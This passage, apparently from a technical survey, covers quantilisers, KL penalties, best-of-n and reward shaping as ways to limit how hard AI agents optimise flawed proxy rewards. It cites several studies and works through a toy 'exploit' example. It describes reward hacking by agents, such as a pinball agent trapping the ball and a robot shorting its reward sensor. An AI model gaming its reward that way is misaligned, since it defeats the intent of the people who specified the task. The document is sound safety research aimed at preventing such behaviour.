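|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.30 (correct) | 0.23 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 10.0 | −10 |

Overestimating the error tenfold loses about two points, while underestimating it by a factor of three loses almost eighteen. The loss jumps between estimates of 0.12 and 0.10, a difference too small for most measurements to detect. A designer who uses this method should therefore err strongly towards overestimating the error.

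Gillen's version replaces the single error figure with a probability distribution φ over utility functions, learned perhaps from human ratings of completed tasks. The designer checks how much probability φ gives to the true values on held-out examples, and so obtains a *generalisation bound*, an upper limit *B* on the average of −log φ(true value) under the base distribution. By the same argument as before, this average is at most (*B* + *C*)/*q* − *C* under the new policy, where *C* is a constant large enough that −log φ + *C* is never negative. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case across all utility functions compatible with that limit.

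The result is often a quantiliser, but sometimes the agent also avoids the very top of the ranking because its estimates there are too noisy. The researcher Alex Altair similarly asked why quantilisers don't also cut off the upper end, in a question listed in *Quantilization*, LessWrong's index of forum posts. In the ten-action example, removing the top 1% would remove the exploit and leave an agent that could earn a true reward of 9. Taylor's theorem gives no reason to do this, since the hidden cost could just as well lie on honest action 9. Cutting off the top helps only if the designer has reason to think that the errors are concentrated there, and in Gillen's scheme φ provides that reason.

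Generalisation bounds are usually loose. Gillen cites one for a network that reads handwritten digits, which limits its error to about 16% when the actual error is around 1.8%. For that reason, he used a bound more than ten times the actual loss in his own toy examples. Rare exploits make it even harder to get a tight bound. A sample of 50 actions from our base distribution has a 61% chance of missing the exploit, in which case the measured error is zero. For errors between 0 and 30, a standard statistical inequality then gives an upper limit of about 5.2, at 95% confidence. With *k* = 5.2 the best setting is *q* = 1, so a designer who had 50 examples and relied on this limit would have to settle for imitation.

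Readers of Gillen's post raised two further objections. One reader pointed out that almost any way of restraining an optimiser is the best answer to some worst-case problem, so proving optimality is less important than showing that the worst-case problem is the right one. The other objection was that people will always be tempted to let the agent optimise slightly more, since each small step does little damage, and may realise only afterwards that they have gone too far. Gillen agreed and hoped that people would be less tempted to adjust a calculated *q* than one set by hand.

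### When the proxy can also be too pessimistic

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. He writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a *hidden reward*, which can be positive or negative, and uses human demonstrations as the base distribution. The demonstrations are adequate to degree *k* if their average hidden reward is at least −*k*. The idea is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will then demonstrate them.

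If the hidden reward can never exceed some ceiling *c*, a quantiliser guarantees that

expected true reward ≥ expected proxy reward − *k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

When *c* = 0, this is Taylor's result. Carey shows that no other policy has a better worst case if *q* is well chosen. But the last term grows quickly. In the ten-action example at *q* = 0.23, a ceiling of 0.1 lowers the guaranteed true reward from 7.7 to about 7.4. A ceiling of 10 lowers it to about −26, which is worse than always taking the exploit.

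An average can hide large gains and losses that cancel out. Suppose that half of the demonstrations score poorly but have a hidden benefit of 1000, and the other half score well but have a hidden harm of 1000. The average hidden reward is zero, so the demonstrations look adequate. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 copies only the high-scoring half, so it does 1000 of hidden harm every time. Taylor had already noted that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

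Carey's other theorems cover hidden rewards with no ceiling. If the hidden reward has a floor, so that no action is worse than the proxy suggests by more than a fixed amount, then either maximising or plain imitation has the best worst case, depending on the numbers. A quantiliser in between has a worse one. If there is no floor either, only imitation guarantees anything.

It is hard to say how often real tasks have a ceiling. A ceiling seems plausible for a narrow job such as painting a car, where the instructions cover most of the benefit and the unmentioned side effects are mainly bad. It is much less plausible for an AI that acts widely in the world, because ordinary human actions have distant consequences, both good and bad, that nobody has measured.

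### Where the base distribution comes from

Demski and Garrabrant ask where anyone would get a trusted distribution, and how to estimate its average error. Gillen suggests using a model that imitates humans, or at least a collection of policies whose outcomes people can evaluate. He also notes that generative models, once fine-tuned or conditioned on a good outcome, already act much like quantilisers. Drawing about 1/*q* samples from such a model and keeping the best one roughly approximates a quantiliser, but this takes a lot of compute when *q* is very small.

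Even a good imitation of human behaviour may be a poor base for a quantiliser on tasks that people find hard. Suppose one human attempt in a million solves a problem honestly, while one in a thousand cheats in a way that scores at least as well. The quantiliser can make both outcomes more likely, but at every setting it will cheat at least a thousand times for each honest solution. Quantilisers therefore suit tasks on which good honest work is uncommon but much more common than successful cheating.

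In return, the agent gives up any action that the base distribution would never take. Its safety comes from this limit, which is also the main reason to doubt that it could compete with a maximiser on ambitious tasks.

### Many choices in a row

Useful agents make long sequences of decisions, and limiting each decision separately limits the whole sequence much less tightly. If an agent quantilises 20 successive decisions at *q* = 0.5, each choice is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but a particular sequence of 20 choices can be 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely.

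One thought experiment from the early work on quantilisers has an AI that buys or sells a single share every minute, with each option equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. Some sequence of trades would spell out the code of a dangerous AI. Every trade in that sequence is ordinary, and no choice is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, yet the base distribution would practically never produce the whole sequence.

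The safe remedy is to quantilise complete plans, so that any sequence of decisions is at most 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution. This leaves the agent little room to improve on that distribution. With *q* = 0.1 and 20 decisions, each decision can become only about 12% more likely on average. The agent also has to consider how it would respond to every possible event, which is seldom practical.

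If decisions are independent and their damage adds up, designers can keep the more generous limit on each decision, and total expected damage stays within 1/*q* times the base level. The same approach works when one action affects what the agent faces next, as long as the damage adds up over the states the agent visits. The limit then applies to how much more often the agent visits each state than the base policy would. If the agent knows its environment, it can compute the best such policy about as efficiently as an ordinary optimal one. Neither version covers the share-trading case, where no trade does damage by itself.

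Gillen suggests a way to build a plan step by step while keeping the limit on the whole plan. The agent draws the first step from the distribution of acceptable complete plans, then the second step from the plans that begin that way, and so on. This amounts to quantilising each step separately when the steps affect the cost independently, and quantilising them together when they interact. One reader objected that the agent would need to know exactly how the plans break down into steps, and that exact breakdowns are rare. An approximation could bring back the plans that are unlikely as a whole even though each step is likely.

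### Is a quantiliser just a maximiser with a short output?

One critic has argued that quantilisers add nothing to the older and less impressive idea of restricting how much an AI can output. On this view, a quantiliser is effectively a perfect maximiser whose strategy must fit into log₂(1/*q*) bits. A quantiliser with *q* = 1/1024 would correspond to a maximiser that can write only ten bits.

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ strategies of at most *n* bits, so if the base distribution favours short strategies, the best of them has a probability of roughly 1/2ⁿ. A quantiliser with a slightly smaller *q* must do at least as well as that strategy. Conversely, a fixed program can generate a long list of random draws from the base distribution. If the list has a few times 2ⁿ entries, at least one will almost certainly be in the top 1/2ⁿ of the distribution. A maximiser can specify that entry by its position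 in the list, which takes about *n* bits. So each agent scores at least as well as the other if its setting is adjusted by a constant number of bits.

This is a helpful measure of strength. Gillen likewise treats −log *q* as the agent's optimisation power, since this is the number of times the agent can halve the set of options. As a very rough guide, Gillen suggests that a 0.001-quantiliser of human behaviour is about as capable as the best person in a thousand. But the same idea has three problems as an argument that the two designs are equally safe.

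First, the comparison covers proxy reward but not hidden cost. In the ten-action example with two bits, or *q* = 0.25, the quantiliser takes the exploit 4% of the time. The maximiser chooses from a list of four actions, and if these are random draws from the base distribution, there is a 3.9% chance that the exploit is among them. The two rates are nearly equal, but once the list is fixed, the maximiser takes the exploit either always or never. If the list is not drawn at random and happens to include the exploit, nothing limits the damage. Carey similarly points out that algorithms that add an imitation bonus to the reward and then choose the single best action may always choose one that the demonstrations almost never include, so their losses have no limit.

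The constant can also weaken the guarantee substantially. Each extra bit doubles the bound on hidden cost, so a constant of ten bits multiplies it by 1024. In the ten-action example, going from two bits to twelve raises the quantiliser's chance of taking the exploit from 4% to 100%.

The assumption about the base distribution is perhaps the most serious problem. A short program that does great harm is fairly probable under a distribution that favours short programs, but may be very improbable under a distribution of human actions. The equivalence therefore does not hold for the base distributions that make a quantiliser useful, so the critic's conclusion that the idea is a failure does not follow.

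### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies quantilisation in a learning agent that observes a false reward in some states. For instance, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The agent explores until it has seen every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

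Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that *m* of the *N* states are corrupt, and that rewards are plentiful enough for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states to pass. In the worst case every corrupt state passes and is worth nothing, while the honest ones are worth only δ. The agent's average regret, meaning the true reward it loses per step compared with the best informed policy, is then at most

1 − δ (1 − *m*/((1 − δ)*N*)).

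A higher δ restricts the agent to better honest states but leaves fewer of them, which can make it more likely to choose a corrupt one. The bound on regret is lowest at δ = 1 − √(*m*/*N*), where it equals 1 − (1 − √(*m*/*N*))². The regret is then at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reward-maximising agent can have a regret close to 1.

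Here again, a formula gives the setting, and the designer has to know how common the faults are. The agent must also be able to stay in any state it chooses, which real tasks rarely allow. Everitt and colleagues define a version for other environments, but its guarantee may be much weaker, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. That version has to sample policies that get their reward from different states, rather than choose at random among all high-scoring policies, because many of those may lead to the same corrupt state.

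They tested the simpler idea in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile appeared to give a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, which was also their true reward, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last column shows what an agent would get if it followed the rule exactly, choosing with equal probability among the tiles that pass.

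| Goal tiles | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Quantilising clearly helped, since Q-learning, the ordinary maximising method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. However, the experiment is a weak test of δ as a control. No tile gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three settings accept the same tiles and should give the same result. They roughly did with two or four goals. With one goal, the trained agents fell well short of the exact rule at the two higher settings, and the rule itself can't explain the shortfall. Observed reward didn't reveal the problem, since it rose from 0.84 to 0.98 in the one-goal grid as δ increased and true reward collapsed.

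The true rewards also varied enormously from one run to the next, which the averages don't show. An agent that settles on one tile earns either about 0.9 or nothing for the rest of the run. A guarantee about the expected cost offers little reassurance if the agent makes an important choice only once.

Everitt and colleagues also considered the boat race, where they suggest a quantilising agent might need to give up only about 20% of the observed reward to choose from a wide range of policies that win the race. This is speculation, but it shows the kind of case that favours the method, where many policies that do the task as intended earn only slightly less observed reward than the exploit.

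### Carey's three tests

Carey tested quantilisers that learned from human players. He ranked the recorded episodes by proxy reward, kept the top fraction *q*, and trained a neural network to imitate the players' actions in those episodes. He compared the results with those from imitating all the recorded episodes and from a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximiser did | Recordings |
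|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely | 380 |

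Only Video Pinball meets the guarantee's condition, because its hidden reward is a penalty and can never be above zero. In the other two environments, the hidden reward has no known upper or lower bound.

The paper gives inconsistent values for *q*. Its description of the methods gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but its chart of results shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The chart uses five training runs, or seeds, for the quantilisers.

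In all three environments, the maximiser got a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilisers beat it on true reward. They did less well against imitation, which ignores the proxy and copies the players. In Hopper, the quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 beat imitation by a wide margin, but those with larger values of *q* did not improve on it substantially. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

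Adjusting *q* had mixed success in controlling the strength of optimisation. Lowering it raised the proxy reward in Mountain Car and Hopper, as it should. There was no clear trend in Video Pinball, the only environment where the theory gave any guarantee.

Part of the explanation is how these agents learn. The theorem assumes that the agent can sample exactly from the top of the base distribution, but Carey's agents had only a limited set of recordings and a network that imitated them imperfectly. At the strictest setting, *q* = 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 recordings for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Video Pinball, so only Hopper had a reasonable amount of data left. Hopper's proxy was also a better guide to performance within the range of human play, since players whose robots leaned further forward tended to do better.

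## How well do temperature, KL penalties and best-of-n set the strength of optimisation?

Quantilisers remain mostly a theoretical design, but the usual ways of fitting a language model to human preferences also start from a base distribution. The two most common, according to Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, are reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and *best-of-n*. The first trains the model to score highly while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. The second leaves the model unchanged, draws *n* answers and returns the highest-scoring one. The score is usually a proxy for human preferences, because it comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The strength parameters are the penalty's coefficient and *n*.

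### The policy that a KL penalty asks for

The KL divergence of a policy π from the base distribution is

KL(π ‖ base) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/base(*a*)),

where log is the natural logarithm. Training tries to maximise

expected proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ base).

*BASIS* (2026) sets out the standard derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each action to zero:

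*r*(*a*) − β (log(π(*a*)/base(*a*)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(*a*) gives

π(*a*) = base(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward term is linear in the probabilities and the penalty is convex, so this solution is the global maximum.

In statistical physics the same formula gives the probabilities of a system's states, with β as the temperature. When β is very high the agent copies the base distribution, and as β approaches zero it becomes a maximiser. A *lower* β therefore means stronger optimisation, whereas in the aspiration designs a higher β does. The "softmax" rule common in reinforcement learning is this formula with a uniform base distribution.

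The formula gives these results for the ten-action example. The last column uses a proxy reward of 40 for the exploit instead of 20.

| β | Chance of the exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Chance if the exploit scores 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 4% | 6.3 | 5.0 | 24% |
| 5 | 15% | 8.3 | 3.8 | 91% |
| 3 | 51% | 13.7 | −1.8 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 90% | 18.7 | −8.2 | Over 99.9% |

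Expected proxy reward rises as β falls, so the coefficient passes the direction test. True reward peaks at about 5.04, near β = 14, barely above the 4.85 the agent would earn by copying the base distribution. The best quantiliser earned 7.7. The penalised agent does badly because it responds to the size of each score. When it raises the odds of action 9 relative to action 1 by a factor of exp(8/β), it also raises the odds of the exploit relative to action 1 by a factor of exp(19/β).

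Calibration is an even bigger problem, because doubling the exploit's score raises its probability at β = 5 from 15% to 91%. The same change doesn't affect a quantiliser, which can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/*q*.

### Prices and budgets

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, read the formula as a theory of bounded rationality. Their agent starts with habitual behaviour, the base distribution, and pays for every change to it. They assume that the cost of an event depends only on its probability, that rarer events cost more, and that the cost of two successive changes is the sum of their separate costs. Only the negative logarithm of the probability satisfies all three conditions. The agent's best trade-off between reward and this cost is the formula above. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

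Ortega and Braun also connect it to Simon's satisficing. An agent that explicitly solved an optimisation problem with costs would face a harder problem than a perfectly rational agent does. They avoid this paradox by having the agent search at random and stop when its resources run out. Only an outside observer uses the formula, to describe the agent's choices. In their example, the agent draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest. This is like Kinniment's ticket machine, except that the agent's resources fix the number of draws in advance.

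At moderate settings, an agent with inverse temperature β can behave very differently from one that picks the best of *n* samples. In the ten-action example, an inverse temperature of 1 makes the exploit more than 99.9% likely, while a single sample contains it 1% of the time. Ortega and Braun conclude that the inverse temperature acts like a number of samples, but their theorem shows only that the two distributions become close when β and *n* are both large. By then, both agents almost always pick the top option.

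β is so hard to calibrate because the penalty for making an action certain depends on the action's base probability, not its reward. For an action with base probability *p*, the penalty is β × log(1/*p*). At β = 5, this is 23 points of reward for the exploit and 11 for action 9. The exploit scores only 20 and action 9 scores only 9, so the agent keeps mixing actions. If the exploit scores 40, its penalty is still 23, which is now less than its reward.

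A designer can fix the KL divergence instead of the penalty coefficient β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent for any one problem, because every KL budget corresponds to some β, but the corresponding β can change when the problem does. At β = 5 the agent's KL divergence is 0.38. If the designer holds the divergence at that value and lets β adjust, the agent can take the exploit at most about 19% of the time, however high the exploit scores.

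This protection is weaker than a quantiliser's when exploits are rare. An exploit with a base probability of one in a million could reach about 4% within the same budget, 40,000 times its original rate. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.23 would limit it to about four in a million. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can concentrate its divergence on a few very unlikely actions, and heavy-tailed errors in the reward can make those actions score highly.

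### What *n* does

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates. If ties never occur, each answer has a rank *u* between 0 and 1, the fraction of base answers that score below it. The highest of *n* independent ranks has density *n u*ⁿ⁻¹. The average of log *u* under that density is −1/*n*, so

KL = log *n* + (*n* − 1) × (−1/*n*) = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Many papers gave this formula as the exact KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The better output can at most double in probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so unlikely that the *n* samples seldom include duplicates, which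 is plausible for long text.

The density also never exceeds *n*, so best-of-n makes no action more than *n* times as likely as before. This is the same kind of guarantee that a quantiliser with *q* = 1/*n* gives. In the ten-action example, best-of-n takes the exploit if it appears among the *n* samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| *n* | Chance of the exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL formula | Actual KL |
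|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.15 | 4.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.9% | 8.9 | 7.1 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.7 | 6.8 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 63% | 16.0 | −3.0 | 3.62 | 3.07 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 20.0 | −10.0 | 5.91 | 4.60 |

As with the quantiliser, raising the exploit's score to 40 or 200 doesn't change these probabilities, but making the exploit more common does. If it is five times as common in the base distribution, best-of-6 selects it 26% of the time. At its best setting, *n* = 6, best-of-n achieves nearly as much true reward as the quantiliser.

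Best-of-6 is more than twice as far from the base distribution in KL divergence as the penalised agent with β = 5, yet it takes the exploit well under half as often. So KL divergence does not measure how much a policy hacks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that a policy may move far from the base in a direction where the proxy is accurate, or move only slightly and concentrate probability on an exploit close to the base.

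### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a model can optimise a learned reward before the results get worse. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

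Proxy reward kept rising, while gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-n: *R* = *d* (*a* − *b d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d* (*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For example, if the curve peaked at *n* = 100, the gain would be gone at about five million samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1).

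Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then found that it held up to *n* = 60,000. Its constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the researchers could predict the height of the peak for other sizes. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

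Gao and colleagues' results were much less encouraging about the KL penalty coefficient, β. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as early stopping would, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger with the penalty. They warned that these results could depend on their other training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and they advised against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

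*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train a model on preferences between answers without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined how the curve's peak depends on the amount of preference data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using the best *n* up to 8,192 for each amount. The peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Under either formula, the returns from more data diminish quickly.

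These curves are averages over many prompts with one kind of proxy error. A designer who has measured part of a curve with the gold model can extrapolate the rest, but cannot tell where the peak is from the proxy reward alone.

### Forecasting the effect of β

Ideally a designer would know what a value of β will do before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that, for the ideal policy, this is possible. Taking logarithms of the formula for that policy gives

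log(π(*a*)/base(*a*)) = *r*(*a*)/β − log *Z*.

Average both sides over the policy's actions, then over the base distribution's actions, and subtract. The constant log *Z* cancels, which leaves

reward gain = β × [KL(π ‖ base) + KL(base ‖ π)].

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*. At β = 5 in the ten-action example, the two divergences are 0.38 and 0.25. Five times their sum is 3.2, which equals the rise in proxy reward from 5.15 to 8.34.

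This equation still refers to the trained policy, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues rewrote it as a covariance under the base distribution. A designer can therefore sample answers from the base model, score them, and weight each in proportion to exp(score/β). The weighted average forecasts the trained policy's average score. If the designer also has true scores for the same answers, averaging those with the same weights forecasts the true reward. On a summarisation task and a safety task, the estimates usually stabilised with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, though more slowly for small β.

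Errors in the proxy matter so much because an error of size *e* multiplies an answer's weight by exp(*e*/β). The exploit's error is 30, so its weight is 403 times what an accurate score would give it at β = 5, and over three million times at β = 2.

A forecast can easily miss such an action, because a sample of 50 from our base distribution will probably contain no exploit. At β = 2, a forecast from such a sample would put the average true reward at around 7.6, but the actual figure is −8.2. Even a thousand samples would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million exploit, which the agent would take a quarter of the time at β = 1.

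Training may not reach the policy that the formula describes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods with the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout, although it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the largest divergences. DPO and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short, even after an extensive search for good training settings. The comparison measures the reward that the methods were optimising, so coming close to the limit isn't evidence of safety. In the ten-action example, the ideal KL-penalised policy is on the limit by definition, but it is worse than best-of-n.

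*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the shortfall in small models where the target distribution is known. With β = 0.02, the trained models produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time but lost most of their variety. Their distance from the target averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, although other policies of the same type could get within 0.36. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes a similar collapse in language models to the form of the penalty. The KL penalty is large when a model produces answers that the base model seldom gives, but much smaller when it drops answers that the base model often gives. A model can therefore settle on a few shortcuts that the base model already used and incur only a small penalty. With β raised to 1, the penalty discouraged all changes alike, including useful ones.

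### Tuning at the moment of use

Best-of-n is easier to tune because the designer can change *n* without retraining anything. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under conditions that best-of-n satisfies, true reward has at most one turning point as a setting such as *n* increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A flawed proxy therefore doesn't always produce a peak. For example, as Wahi notes, a reward model that adds the same constant to every score gets every score wrong but still ranks the answers correctly.

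A single turning point makes the best setting easy to find. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, converts proxy scores to ranks and solves for the setting at which the slope of the true reward is zero. They applied it to best-of-n and to two variants:

- *Soft best-of-n* draws *n* answers and chooses among them at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, and as λ grows the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.
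- *Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number of answers, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the best. When proxy scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, it comes very close to the ideal KL-penalised policy without any training.

For soft best-of-n, the slope is zero when the proxy rank and the true reward have zero covariance among the returned answers. The designer should therefore increase λ as long as higher-ranked answers among those returned still tend to have higher true reward.

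In a simulation, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for the top-scoring ones. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. They also trained small proxy models on preferences from a larger model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Wherever hacking appeared, the tuned methods kept true reward at or near its peak. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

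Converting scores to ranks is a safeguard, although Khalaf and colleagues did it mainly to simplify the mathematics. If the exploit in the ten-action example scores 10 because it ranks tenth, a KL penalty with β = 2 gives it a probability of 5.6% instead of 90%, and true reward rises from −8.2 to 6.6. Raising the exploit's raw score further has no effect.

HedgeTune needs true-reward scores for a sample of answers. It works well for common faults that appear in the sample. If the sample contained no exploit, true reward would appear to keep improving as *n* increased, and the method would recommend the largest *n* available.

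### One β, many strengths

The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Two teams that both report β = 0.05 may optimise at very different strengths if their reward models use different scales.

The same β also has different effects on different prompts, even when the reward scale is fixed. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the penalised policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 0.5. That raises a success rate of 1% to 7% and one of 90% to 98.5%, but the gain is much larger for prompts on which the model already succeeds half the time, where the rate rises from 50% to 88%.

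*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the same β produced different KL divergences in models of different sizes, which made the models hard to compare. The researchers therefore fixed the divergence at 0.15 by having a controller adjust β during training. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter model, β averaged 0.23 but ranged from 0.05 to 7.76. A designer choosing a constant β would have had no way of knowing which part of that range was right.

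The values of the KL coefficient β that work differ between recent experiments, so each new set-up needs its own search. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the lowest value tested, 0.002, gave the best result, with the gold rating peaking at 1,122 on a chess-style scale, compared with under 400 at β = 0.1. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), 0.03 beat both a higher and a lower value. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that 0.04 delayed a collapse in training on mathematics problems but substantially lowered accuracy.

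Some developers have stopped using the penalty. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that when a program could check answers against known solutions, researchers lowered β from 0.04 to 0.001 and then often to zero, because there was no learned reward model to exploit. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with an automatic checker that makes mistakes, and finds that without a penalty the model ends up either entirely good or entirely bad, depending on how unreliable the checker is. Any positive β produces a stable mixture instead, but as β approaches zero, that mixture can become arbitrarily close to entirely bad.

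### A threshold for every prompt

If the same β has different effects on different prompts, the designer could adjust the reward to compensate. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other responds as well as it can. The designer chooses a reward function with values between 0 and *B*, and the language model responds with the KL-penalised policy for that reward. The designer aims to maximise the user's average utility under that policy.

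Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a base model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Using those values as rewards at β = 1 raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%. The designer does better by exaggerating the user's preference, since rewards of 0 and 3 raise the share to 69%.

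The best reward function gives the full *B* to answers whose utility is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold must equal the average utility of the resulting policy, because making an answer more likely raises the average only if the answer is better than average. The threshold therefore differs from prompt to prompt, and the designer can estimate it by sampling a few answers from the base model.

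This is the satisficer's step function again, but with a KL penalty that determines how the model chooses among acceptable answers. It also restores a limit the ordinary penalty lacks, which is that no answer can become more than exp(*B*/β) times as likely as before. If we set this factor to 10 in the ten-action example and use proxy reward as the utility, the threshold is about 7.7.

| Exploit's proxy reward | Threshold | Chance of the exploit | Expected true reward |
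|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7 | 3.3% | 6.8 |
| 40 | 8.6 | 4.8% | 6.2 |
| 200 | 22.9 | 9.2% | 3.6 |

A high-scoring exploit still does damage by raising the average, and therefore the threshold, until no honest action passes. But its probability never exceeds 10%, whereas the ordinary penalty at β = 5 gave an exploit with a score of 40 a probability of 91%. The limit depends on the designer's choice of *B*/β. With a factor of 100 instead of 10, the exploit is the only action that passes, even at its original score, and the agent takes it half the time.

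Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of the threshold on two language models with about 8 billion parameters each. It had the highest average reward in every setting, though often by a small margin, such as 3.33 against 3.23 without shaping. GPT-4 rated its answers as good as or better than those of the unshaped method about two thirds of the time. Another method, which standardised the rewards without limiting them, sometimes did worse than the base model.

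### KAPPO and the choice of *k*

Developers who train models to reason have a related worry, called *sharpening*. Training may raise the success rate on a single attempt mainly by making the model repeat solutions it could already produce, while shrinking the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) describes KAPPO, a method that controls sharpening with a number *k*. KAPPO rewards the model for the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k), minus the usual KL penalty.

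They proved that this is equivalent to ordinary training on single attempts with a different β for each prompt:

effective β = β / (*k* (1 − *p*\*)ᵏ⁻¹),

where *p*\* is the success rate of the best policy on that prompt. Since *p*\* also depends on the effective β, KAPPO has to solve an equation for it, using the original model's success rate. The table gives the solutions for β = 0.5.

| Success rate before training | After, with *k* = 1 | After, with *k* = 4 | Effective β with *k* = 4 |
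|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 88% | 61% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% | About 130 |

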